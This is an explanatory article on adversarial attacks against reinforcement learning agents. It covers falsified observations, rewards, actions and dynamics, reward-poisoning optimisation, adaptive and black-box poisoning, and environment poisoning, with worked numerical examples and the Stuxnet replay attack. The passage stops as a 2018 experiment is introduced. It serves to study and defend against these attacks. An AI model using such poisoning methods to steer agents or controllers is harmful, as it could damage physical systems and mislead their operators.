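# Why reinforcement learning agents can keep maximising reward in a fooled environment, and why slow recovery matters for safety-critical use

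## How a reinforcement learning agent learns, and which of its signals can be attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers use it when nobody can specify the right behaviour in advance, and researchers have applied it to robots, traffic signals, driverless cars and power grids. The agent learns only from the measurements and rewards that reach it. If an attacker falsifies those, the agent can keep collecting high rewards while the real system fails, and an agent that is still learning can retain what it learned from the false data after the attack ends.

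Something close to the first half of this has happened in industry, to a controller that did not learn. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the earliest known variant of Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. This variant attacked the system that protected the centrifuges from excess gas pressure. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, then shut the valves that let gas out of the centrifuges while fresh gas kept flowing in. The plant's control program kept running, but its inputs showed normal pressure and its commands no longer had any effect. The control-room screens showed the same replayed readings as the real pressure climbed. How much damage this did is unclear. Langner could not establish how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and a later variant, which attacked rotor speed, did not use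 the replay. A learning controller would also have adjusted its behaviour to fit the replayed readings.

### The decision process

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, and a working chemical plant illustrates its parts. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a purification tower about every 15 minutes to keep the tower's level stable and recover as much waste heat as possible. An agent has done this job since 2022, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by the control-system supplier Yokogawa.

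The *state* $s$ is the tower's level, temperatures and feed composition at one moment. The *action* $a$ is a setting of the valves. A *transition* takes the tower to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The *reward* $r$ is a number that scores the step. A designer might make it rise with recovered heat and fall when the level drifts. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that picks an action in each state.

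The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected *discounted return*, the sum of all rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, sets the weight on later reward. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now at $\gamma = 0.9$, and about nine tenths as much at $\gamma = 0.99$. A high $\gamma$ lets the agent accept a small loss now for a larger gain later, but it also lets a false reward many steps away affect the agent's current choice.

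In practice the agent rarely receives $s$ itself. Its sensors deliver an observation that may be partial or noisy, so *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a "partially observable" version of the model as the basis for its survey of attacks. Similarly, the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent, can differ from the true reward, which is what the designers want counted. The agent can only maximise the observed reward.

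### Learning from samples

Q-learning, one of the foundational methods, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions afterwards. In the simplest version these estimates sit in a table with one entry per state and action. After each step the agent changes one entry. The rule, which Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, use as their baseline, sets a target $y$ and then moves the entry part of the way towards it:

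$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(y - Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)\bigr)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves toward the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action $b$ in the next state. That value is itself an estimate from the same table. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and it means an error in one entry can spread to the entries for actions that lead to that state.

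Suppose an entry stands at 4, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a best next value of 5. A true reward of 1 makes the target 5.5 and moves the entry to 4.15. If an attacker changes the reward to 11, the target becomes 15.5 and the entry moves to 5.15. The rule works the same way in both cases because it has no term for the true reward and no term that tests whether 11 is plausible.

In this sense, such an agent starts with "little prior knowledge". *Reinforcement Learning for Model-Free Control of a Cooling Network* presents this as an advantage, because the agent does not need a model of the system it controls. Designers still choose the states, actions, reward and discount, but the agent has no built-in assumptions about which rewards and transitions are plausible. An engineer who knew that the outlet valves at Natanz were shut would have distrusted a flat pressure reading, because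 gas that flows in and cannot leave raises the pressure. A new Q-table contains none of that physics. "Model-based" agents do estimate the transitions and rewards before they plan, but they usually estimate them from the same stream of samples, as Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*.

The agent also has to try actions whose value it cannot yet estimate well, which is called *exploration*. The common method is $\epsilon$-greedy, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest $Q$. Designers normally set $\epsilon$ to zero after training.

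Exploration and mistakes both cost reward. *Regret* measures that cost, as the true reward lost by comparison with the best policy. Over $T$ episodes it is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \left( V^{*} - V^{\pi_i} \right)$$

where $V^{*}$ is the expected true return of the best policy and $V^{\pi_i}$ that of the policy in use in episode $i$. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Huang and colleagues describe one algorithm whose regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{D}$ when an attacker chooses how long to hold back each episode's feedback, $D$ being the total delay. Researchers can calculate regret when they have the true rewards. An agent on false rewards cannot, and its regret may climb while its score looks fine.

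Tables only suit small problems, so a deep Q-network (DQN) estimates $Q$ with a neural network instead. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) describes the two additions that keep its training stable. The first is a *replay memory*, which stores past steps $(s, a, r, s')$. The agent trains on random batches from this memory because consecutive steps are too similar to serve as independent samples. False steps go into the same memory, which can slow recovery later. The second is a *target network*, a copy of the main network that supplies the bootstrapped part of the target. It stays fixed between periodic updates so that the target does not shift at every step. DQN also scales rewards into the range from −1 to +1, which limits the size of any one false reward, but the agent still cannot distinguish a false +1 from a true one.

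### Four points of attack

At each step of the loop, the environment produces a state and a reward, the agent receives them and picks an action, and the machine carries it out. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a suite of more than sixty test tasks around this loop, with disturbances to the observed state, the observed reward, the action and the environment's dynamics.

An attack on the observation gives the agent a false state $\tilde{s}_t$ in place of $s_t$ without changing the real system. The attacker has to intercept the data between sensor and agent, or interfere with the sensor itself, for instance by shining a laser into a camera. The knowledge required varies a lot. In their 2017 experiments, Behzadan and Munir assumed an attacker who could alter the pixels of an Atari game but not its score. That attacker needed the weights of the agent's network at every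 moment, but not the reward function, the dynamics or the exploration method. An attacker without the weights can train a replica and design the false inputs against that. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, report that more than 70% of the false inputs made for one DQN also worked on another. However, *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that building a replica requires the original training environment, a record of what the agent observed and did, or the chance to query the agent.

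Reward attacks replace $r_t$ with $\tilde{r}_t$, so the attacker must control the channel that carries the reward or the files that store it. Theoretical work tends to assume a capable attacker. In the review by Huang and colleagues, one attacker knows almost everything about the learning process but can change rewards only in certain states, while another knows the learner's algorithm and can rewrite every reward in a stored training set. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, thought reward attacks a poor fit for power grids, where the reward function sits inside secured computer systems, and studied false measurements instead. False measurements can sometimes corrupt the reward too. If a vehicle's reward depends on its distance from a destination and GPS supplies that distance, an attacker who fakes the GPS signal corrupts both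 the reward and the observation.

In an attack on actions, the agent chooses $a_t$ but the machine executes a different action, $\tilde{a}_t$. The attacker needs some control over the actuator, the link to it, or the processor that chooses the action. Slooff and colleagues attacked the processor by briefly disturbing the supply voltage or clock of a microcontroller. This requires physical access, precise timing and knowledge of the code, though not of the learned values. Their test firmware made the timing easier by raising a signal at the right moment, which an unmodified device would not do. Huang and colleagues found very few studies of attacks on an agent's actuators. In a later summary, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) singles out a method by Lee and colleagues that cuts the total reward further than their alternative by spreading its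 changes over both action dimensions and time steps.

The last target is the dynamics, the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$. An attacker can move obstacles on a real road or change a setting in the simulator where the agent trains. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes an easier method, in which the attacker shuffles the states that the agent observes during training. The agent then learns from false transitions, although the attacker never changed the real dynamics or needed to know the exact probabilities. The four categories therefore overlap, because consistently falsified observations affect a learning agent in the same way as altered dynamics. "Fooled environment" refers to the environment as it appears to the agent after any of these attacks, through corrupted observations, rewards or dynamics.

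Other papers classify the attacks differently. Wu and colleagues put attacks on the agent's own network in a separate category, and Behzadan and Munir's 2018 paper lists the replay memory as a target. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most work on attacks dealt with rewards, whereas Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that most attacks targeted the state and fewer targeted reward or action. Both describe published research, which is weak evidence of what a real attacker would try first.

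### Learning agents and frozen policies

The same false signal affects an agent that is still learning differently from one whose policy its designers have frozen. Attacks on learning are called poisoning, and they usually aim to make the agent adopt a *target policy*, the behaviour the attacker wants. An agent with a frozen policy cannot learn new behaviour, so the attacker has to keep interfering to sustain the misbehaviour.

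| Point of attack | Agent still learning | Frozen policy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Learns values for situations that did not occur | Picks wrong actions while the false readings last |
| Reward | Learns to prefer the wrong actions | Acts as before, though its score may mislead its operators |
| Action | Credits the outcome to an action that the machine did not perform | Machine does the wrong thing; policy stays intact |
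| Dynamics | Fits its policy to a false world | Meets conditions that its training did not cover |

The reward row shows the sharpest difference between training and use. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) treats reward poisoning as a problem only during training, because the reward function does not directly affect how a finished policy performs. For the other rows, hardware experiments by Slooff and colleagues compare the two phases directly. Faults during use changed the action the agent selected but not its stored values, while faults during learning could corrupt those values, and the corruption persisted. In a simulated traffic-light controller that learned while in use, one injected infinite value made the accumulated waiting time of vehicles 148 times worse, with under 4% of the Q-table corrupted.

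If the policy is frozen, an attack affects it only temporarily, but the effect on the machine may last longer. One wrong valve setting can leave a tower in a state from which even a perfect policy needs hours to return to normal operation.

### Robustness, resilience and two kinds of recovery

This field still largely uses the definitions from Behzadan and Munir's 2017 paper. *Robustness* is the ability to maintain the desired function under attack, and *resilience* is the ability to recover from attack. An agent can recover while the attack is still going on, and some of theirs regained performance this way by learning to cope with it. Tjhay and colleagues made much the same distinction for power grids in 2025.

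A system can have either robustness or resilience without the other. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes policies that recover well from a bad starting position but fail under constant noise, because small errors keep causing them to choose the wrong action. It also describes policies that tolerate constant noise but cannot recover from an unusual state, often because they saw few such states in training. A single number therefore cannot measure both qualities. Huang and colleagues propose three measures for resilience: the time from the first successful attack to recovery, the worst drop in performance during that time, and the performance gap that remains at the end.

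*Policy recovery* is the return of the agent's behaviour to an acceptable standard, and *physical recovery* is the return of the controlled system to a safe state. Tjhay and colleagues measured rough proxies for both on a small simulated grid, run by an already trained agent whose readings they falsified. They timed how long the reward took to climb back from its low point and how long the grid took to resemble an undisturbed run again. When the attacker had learned when and how to strike, the reward took about 518 steps on average and the grid about 1,057, or roughly 43 and 88 hours at five minutes a step.

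The grid does not always recover later than the reward. It recovered sooner under the other attacks tested, which were random faults and a simpler calculated attack. Resemblance to an undisturbed run is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a grid can settle into a different arrangement that is just as safe.

Some physical damage is permanent. Langner thinks the pressure attack at Natanz was meant to strain the centrifuge rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack. A rotor weakened that way stays weak after the true readings come back.

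## How corrupted rewards and dynamics give the agent a different task

A learning algorithm still works under poisoning, but it finds a good policy for a decision process that the attacker has substituted for the real one. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the substitute an "adversarial MDP" (Markov decision process). It keeps the states, actions and transitions of the real task and changes only the rewards. As long as the substitute stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary learning problem, so an algorithm that is reliable on ordinary problems is reliable on this one too. The attacker can therefore predict roughly what the agent will learn without knowing which algorithm it uses.

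### A machine that earns reward while broken

Suppose a machine has two states, Normal and Damaged, and the discount factor is 0.9. In Normal, "run gently" gives a reward of 1 and leaves the machine in Normal, while "run hard" gives 1.5 and moves it to Damaged. In Damaged, "continue" and "repair" both give 0, but "continue" leaves the machine there and "repair" returns it to Normal.

Running gently forever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Running hard once, repairing the machine and running gently after that is worth $1.5 + 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = 9.6$, so the extra half point does not make up for the step lost to the repair. An agent that receives the true rewards learns to run gently.

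Suppose a false signal gives a reward of 1 for "continue". Staying in Damaged then appears to be worth 10, and running hard to get there $1.5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10.5$.

| Plan, starting in Normal | True worth | Apparent worth under the false signal |
|---|---|---|
| Run gently for ever | 10 | 10 |
| Run hard once, repair, then run gently | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Run hard, then continue for ever | 1.5 | 10.5 |

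The agent now wrecks the machine and leaves it wrecked, and its observed return is higher than any policy could earn in the uncorrupted environment. Its regret is zero when measured on the false rewards, but on the true rewards it loses 8.5 every time it starts from Normal.

The agent's choice in Normal changed even though the attacker never altered a reward there, because bootstrapping carried the error over from Damaged. Suppose the agent starts with the correct values in Damaged, 9 for "repair" and 8.1 for "continue", and the learning rate is 1 to keep the arithmetic short. One exploratory "continue" raises that action's value to $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$. This is higher than the value of "repair", so the agent now chooses to stay in Damaged, and the value of "continue" keeps climbing towards 10. After six "continue" steps it is 9.47. If the agent then returns to Normal and happens to run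 hard, the value of running hard becomes $1.5 + 0.9 \times 9.47 = 10.02$, just above the value of running gently.

A false reward above 0.9 makes "continue" better than "repair", but "run hard" becomes attractive only above about 0.94. Between these values, the agent treats a healthy machine properly but never repairs one that it has damaged by accident.

When an agent has a long-term objective, a false reward affects the value of actions taken many steps earlier. A bonus $F$ that arrives ten steps from now adds $\gamma^{10}F$ to the value of the present action, which is about $0.35F$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ but only $0.001F$ at $\gamma = 0.5$. Lowering the discount factor is still a poor defence, because it also reduces the weight the agent gives to real future consequences. At $\gamma = 0.5$, running gently and running hard once then repairing are both worth 2 under the machine's true rewards,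 so the agent has no reason to avoid the damage even without an attack.

False dynamics can have the same effect even when every reward is left unchanged. If the agent trains in a simulator where running hard does no damage, running hard appears to be worth $1.5/(1-0.9) = 15$. On the real machine, which needs a repair after each hard run, it is worth 7.9. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes a related weakness in agents that plan with a learned model of the transitions. A small error in the model compounds at each step of the plan and can become large over a long horizon.

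### The attacker's optimisation problem

An attacker who wants a particular policy, and wants to change as little as possible, has a well-defined mathematical problem. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, state it in essentially this form:

$$\min_{R}\ \lVert R - \bar{R} \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho^{\pi^\dagger}(R) \;\ge\; \rho^{\pi}(R) + m \quad \text{for every other policy } \pi$$

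Here $\bar{R}$ is the true reward function, a list with one number for each state-action pair, and $R$ is a candidate replacement. The Euclidean distance between the two lists is $\lVert R - \bar{R} \rVert_2$. The target policy is $\pi^\dagger$, and $\pi$ ranges over all other deterministic policies. The score $\rho^{\pi}(R)$ is the expected discounted return of $\pi$ under $R$, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to put it on the scale of a single step's reward. The target policy's score must exceed the score of every such $\pi$ by at least the margin $m > 0$. The attacker needs this margin because a learner often stops at a policy whose score is only close to the best, and the margin leaves the target policy as the only one that close.

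Checking every policy would be impractical for all but tiny tasks, since ten states with four actions each already allow more than a million policies. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) proved in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* that the attacker only has to check the policies that differ from the target in a single state. In this example, there are 30 of them. If the attacker changes only the rewards, the problem is also convex, so standard software can reliably find the optimum. A solution always exists if every policy eventually visits every state.

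Banihashem and colleagues computed one for a chain of four states. Their target policy scored 0.11 on the poisoned rewards and −0.42 on the true ones, where the best policy scored 0.34. (The caption of their figure swaps the two labels for the target policy, but the comparison that follows it only makes sense this way round.)

Distance is a sensible measure of an attack's size if the attacker edits the reward function once, before training. If the agent learns step by step, the measure must instead count every step at which the observed reward differs from the true one. The false signal in the machine example then adds 1 to the total at every step while the machine stays broken. Rakhsha and colleagues avoid this by leaving the rewards for the target actions unchanged and penalising all other actions, so the attacker has to change fewer rewards as the agent learns the target policy.

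A follow-up paper, *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), gives the smallest penalty that works. This penalty equals what the agent would gain by deviating once and then returning to the target policy, plus an allowance for the margin. To make the agent run the machine hard and leave it damaged, an attacker would have to take a little over 0.85 off the reward for "run gently" and a little over 1.35 off the reward for "repair". Once the agent follows the target policy, it receives its true rewards, 1.5 followed by zeros, and every alternative appears to be worse. A poisoned agent may therefore see an accurate but very low score, rather than an inflated one, and treat it as the best available.

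The cost of this kind of attack depends on how well the agent learns. For agents that maximise average reward, the 2020 paper bounds how often the agent departs from the target policy over $T$ steps. Slightly simplified, the bound is

$$\text{share of steps off target} \;\le\; \frac{\text{Regret}(T, \hat{M}) + \text{constant}}{m\,T}$$

where $\hat{M}$ is the poisoned process. If regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and the margin is 0.1, then, ignoring the constant, the bound falls from 10% after 10,000 steps to 1% after a million. A better algorithm has lower regret, so it obeys the attacker sooner and at less expense. The 2021 paper puts it neatly: the agent's learning efficiency will "backfire".

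Transitions are harder to exploit than rewards. The attacker can make an action look bad by having it lead to worse states, but this only helps as far as states differ in value. Rakhsha and colleagues note that an attack on transitions alone may have no solution. Changing rewards and transitions together can require less manipulation than changing either alone, but the general optimisation problem is no longer convex.

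### Poisoning that adapts to the learner

The attacks described so far fix the false rewards in advance. An adaptive attacker instead chooses each one based on what the agent has learned by then. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied how much difference it makes if the attacker can read a Q-learning agent's entire Q-table at every step.

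Zhang and colleagues first showed that an attack fails if its changes to the rewards are too small, however they are chosen. If the attacker can shift each reward by at most $\Delta$, the agent's learned values converge to within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones, provided that it keeps trying every action and its learning rate declines on a suitable schedule. In Normal, the machine's two actions differ in value by 0.4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an attacker would have to raise one by 0.2 and lower the other by 0.2, which takes a $\Delta$ of at least 0.02. Below that, the agent learns the right policy whatever the attacker does. They also derived a limit above which an attack always succeeds. For the policy of running the machine hard and never repairing it, that limit is 0.855. For most values of $\Delta$ between the two limits, their theorems don't determine whether an attack can succeed.

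Their main experiment used a chain of five states with a goal at one end. Each move gave a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gave 1. The attacker wanted the agent to walk away from the goal and into a wall. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. Under a fixed attack, limited to changes of 0.2, the agent was off the target policy for about 9,430 steps on average. The figure fell to 30.4 steps under an adaptive attack with a limit of 1, and to 13 under the best version, which the researchers tuned with reinforcement learning.

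That comparison favours adaptation, because the adaptive attacker could make changes five times as large, equal to the reward for reaching the goal. When its changes were limited to 0.1, adaptation brought no advantage. In a fairer test, every attacker had the same limit of 2, and the chain's length varied from 3 states to 12. The time needed grew exponentially with length for the best fixed attack found, but only linearly for the adaptive attacks. This is because an agent exploring at random takes very long to reach distant states, and an adaptive attacker can use false rewards to lead it there.

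Reading the agent's table in real time is a lot to assume of an attacker, but cruder adaptive attacks need less access. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) simulate a wireless network in which an agent steers radio signals off a reflecting panel. Their attacker waits until the agent is doing well and then shrinks its rewards or reverses their sign. As a defence, they clip each reward to a fixed range and discard it if it lies more than two standard deviations from the recent average. This should catch large, abrupt changes, but it would not catch the false signal in the machine example, where the bogus 1 for "continue" equals the reward the agent has been getting for running gently. After a long spell of gentle running, the filter would be more likely to discard the true 0 than the false 1.

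### Attacks that know neither the agent nor the task

In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only states, actions and rewards, and knows neither the learning algorithm nor the environment's dynamics. Xu, Zeng and Singh tested such attacks on deep agents that learn online, meaning while they interact with the environment. Their attacker picks an arbitrary action for each state and penalises the agent either for taking it or for taking any other action. This often works in a maze, because ruling out one direction at each junction will probably cut off the only route to the exit.

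The experiments covered six algorithms on eight simulated control tasks, with ten runs per setting, and let the attacker corrupt between 0.5% and 20% of the training steps. They also capped the total change in an episode below the gap between the best and worst possible episode scores. In most cases, even the best policy the agent found during training performed much worse than without the attack. The attack failed in some cases, such as against one variant of DQN on a simulated moon landing, and which of the two penalties worked better varied by task.

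Corrupting the same number of steps at random mostly had little effect. In the machine example, adding 0.5 to every reward adds 5 to every plan's total, so the plans stay in the same order. False rewards change what the agent learns only if they favour some actions over others. Random faults will seldom do this, which is reassuring, but it makes tests with random noise weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a deliberate attack.

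These attacks aim only to make the agent perform badly. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) instead tried to make the agent learn a specific target policy, using a penalty that grows with the distance between the agent's action and the target action. They tested the attack on MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill (240,000 training steps), and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot (600,000 steps), with ten runs per setting. When the penalty was large enough, the agents took actions close to the target for most of training. When the total budget was slightly below what the attack needed, the agents still mostly chose the target actions after the budget ran out.

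However, this attacker has more to work with than the term "black-box" suggests. Some of the target policies were random, but others were competent ones that Xu and Singh had already trained in the same environment, which someone who knew nothing about the environment could not easily do. Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) describe a way round this problem when many agents learn the same task in turn. The attacker sets the first few agents' rewards by coin flip, which pushes an efficient learner to try everything, and uses the resulting data to work out penalties for the later agents. In theory, the total effort comes close to that of an attacker who knew the environment from the start.

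Access to the reward channel may also be easier to get than it sounds. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of a seller on an e-commerce site who posts fake purchases and reviews to mislead the ranking system. When the agent learns from stored data, the attacker can edit that data. Wu and colleagues' survey covers one black-box attack of this type, Xu and co-authors' Policy Contrast Attack, which makes the best behaviour in the data set look poor and the worst look good.

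### Poisoning the environment itself

An attacker with no access to the reward signal may still be able to change the conditions in which the agent trains. In *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022), the attacker controlled only the wind in a simulated moon landing. The agent was supposed to land a spacecraft between two flags, but the attacker wanted it to hover beside the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps.

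The attacker was itself a reinforcement learning agent, which had practised on a stand-in learner and adjusted the wind once every 80 training episodes. An attack counted as a success if the spacecraft's path was more than 90% similar to the attacker's target path. A DQN agent reached nearly 100% within two adjustments, or 160 episodes. An agent using proximal policy optimisation, a popular method that adjusts the policy directly, passed 90% within three adjustments. An agent using an older, related method that updates its policy less often took ten. As with reward poisoning, the attack worked soonest on the agents that learned fastest.

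The DQN and proximal policy optimisation agents then hovered in the original, unaltered wind too. If their designers had frozen the policies at that point, the agents would have kept hovering without any further attack.

Environment poisoning can involve large changes. In a second task, an agent crossed hilly terrain and the attacker could change the elevation of each cell. Forcing the agent onto the target route took changes of 40% to 54% of the maximum allowed. Attack strategies that made smaller changes took longer to train, 800 episodes rather than 300 in one comparison. Anyone who compared the terrain with the original map would have noticed the changes, but an agent that has only ever seen the altered terrain cannot make that comparison.

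### When rewards cannot be poisoned cheaply

Most of this research aims to show that an attack works, so it provides little evidence about how often attacks fail. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when reward poisoning can succeed in a broad class of tasks called linear Markov decision processes. In these tasks, each state-action pair has a list of features $\phi(s,a)$, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of those features. The reward is $\phi(s,a) \cdot \theta$, where $\theta$ is a list of weights.

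This structure restricts the attacker, because actions that share features also share changes in value. For example, a dial might have settings low, medium and high, where the features of "medium" are the average of the other two. Whatever weights the attacker induces, the value of "medium" will be the average of the values of "low" and "high", so no reward function of this form can make the agent prefer "medium" to both. In a plain table, the attacker can change each entry separately, limited only by how large the changes can be.

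The test for a given target policy is another convex optimisation problem. It finds the weights that give the target action the largest possible lead, $m^*$, over every other action in each state that the target policy visits. The weights must stay within a fixed size and leave the rewards for the target actions unchanged. If $m^* > 0$, the attacker can force the target policy on any learner whose average regret shrinks to zero, and the average amount of tampering per episode also shrinks towards zero. If $m^* \le 0$, there is at least one standard algorithm, with no special defences, against which the total tampering keeps growing in proportion to the number of episodes. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such tasks intrinsically robust. Earlier work had found isolated cases; *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a 2022 paper by Rangi and colleagues on the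 limits of changing only rewards or only actions. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that an example from that paper has $m^* = -0.1$ and is therefore intrinsically robust.

The researchers tested the theory on HalfCheetah, MountainCar and a pendulum-balancing task. These tasks aren't linear, so they first trained a neural network to find features that make each one approximately linear. The features differed between training runs, so the same task could be classed as vulnerable on one run and robust on another. For each task, they collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust versions and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes, with targets such as making the robot run backwards. In the versions classed as vulnerable, the attacker's corruption tapered off every time, and the agent adopted the target policy in 97% to 100% of cases. In those classed as robust, the corruption failed to taper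 off in 92% to 95% of cases, and the agent resisted the target policy in 88% to 93%.

So the test predicts well, but up to 12% of the versions it labelled robust were successfully attacked. According to the paper, a verdict on the linear version also may not hold for the original task. The same task could get either verdict depending on the features the agent happens to learn, so a designer cannot certify a task once and rely on the result after retraining. "Robust" means only that an attack takes a lot of resources, and someone with enough resources and steady access could keep it going. The verdict also applies to one exact target policy, and a slightly different one might do just as much damage. It covers only false rewards, so it offers no protection against an attacker who changes the wind.

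## How false observations steer a trained agent over many steps

An attacker cannot poison a frozen policy, but can still steer it one action at a time by controlling its readings. Each of those actions changes the real system.

### One false reading at a time

Suppose a frozen policy controls the liquid level in a tower. It raises the level by 4 points when the reading is 50 or lower, and lowers it by 4 points when the reading is higher. With accurate readings, a level that starts at 52 alternates between 52 and 48. Now suppose an attacker subtracts 10 points from every reading.

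| Step | True level | Reading | Action | Next true level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 42 | Raise | 56 |
| 2 | 56 | 46 | Raise | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 50 | Raise | 64 |
| 4 | 64 | 54 | Lower | 60 |

In step 1 the real state is 52 and the altered observation is 42. The policy picks the action that would be right at 42, but the tower is at 52. The same thing happens at every step, and the level ends up moving between 60 and 64. If the tower overflows at 62, the attacker has caused a spill with readings that were never more than 10 points off.

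The standard model of this situation is the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, which *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced. It adds two things to the ordinary decision process: an adversary $\nu$, which replaces the true state with a false one, and a set $B(s)$ of the false states that the adversary may use when the true state is $s$. One step then runs as follows:

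$$\tilde{s}_t = \nu(s_t) \in B(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The policy acts on the false observation $\tilde{s}_t$, but the next state and the reward depend on the true state $s_t$ and the action taken. This attacker can therefore lower the true reward only by getting the agent to choose bad actions.

In most studies, $B(s)$ contains every state in which no single measurement differs from its true value by more than a limit $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the exploration rate, also written $\epsilon$). In the tower, $\epsilon$ is 10 points. The limit roughly represents the error an operator would fail to notice, although an attack can also hide by matching the statistics of normal data. The model leaves out cruder deceptions such as the replay at Natanz, which would soon have exceeded any small limit because the real pressure kept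 moving away from the recorded one. The size of $\epsilon$ also depends on the units of measurement, so a limit of 0.05 in one study may allow a much stronger attack than 0.15 in another.

An ordinary decision process always has a best fixed rule for choosing an action from the current state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that the state-adversarial version may have no fixed rule that is best against the worst attack.

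### Why errors build up, and when they matter most

When a false observation misleads an agent into a wrong action, the agent has to choose its next action from the state that mistake produced, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) describes errors that cascade through a trajectory and compound.

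*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tests an agent on a grid of 25 cells. The agent loses 1 point per move, gains 10 for reaching the gold and loses 10 for hitting a bomb. An attacker may report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. An ordinary Q-learning agent averaged 7.35 points without an attack and −612 against attackers trained to exploit its decision rule. Hitting a bomb loses only 10 points and ends the episode, so nearly all of that loss came from hundreds of moves that reached neither the gold nor a bomb.

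Random errors usually do much less harm because they tend to cancel out. If the tower's readings were randomly off by up to 10 points in either direction, a true level of 60 would read somewhere between 50 and 70, and the policy would almost always lower it. Venkatesh and colleagues found the same pattern on a continuous version of their grid, five units wide, with $\epsilon = 0.25$. The ordinary agent scored 4.08 with true readings, 4.34 with random noise, and about −18 and −21 under two attacks matched to its decision rule. Even changing many actions does little damage if the agent can correct them on the next move. A standard attack that pushes the agent away from its preferred action at each step changed that action in 28% of the states visited, but the score stayed at 4.06.

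The effect of false observations depends on how much error the task tolerates. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, random noise with $\epsilon = 0.05$ cut the ordinary agent's average score from 500 to 291.

The timing of an attack matters because mistakes are harder to recover from in some states than in others. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, an agent can still recover when an attacker hides nearly everything from it, but if the attacker fully corrupts its observations as it crosses, the bridge becomes virtually impassable, however long the agent has trained. An attacker who waits for such moments can interfere less often. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) tested this on five Atari games and found that well-timed attacks lowered the score as much as attacks at every step, with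 a quarter as many attacks. A second tactic in the same paper lured agents to a chosen state more than 70% of the time.

### The 2018 experiment: a new goal without retraining

In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) asked whether an attacker could go beyond leading a frozen agent to one state and make it pursue a different reward for as long as the attack lasted.

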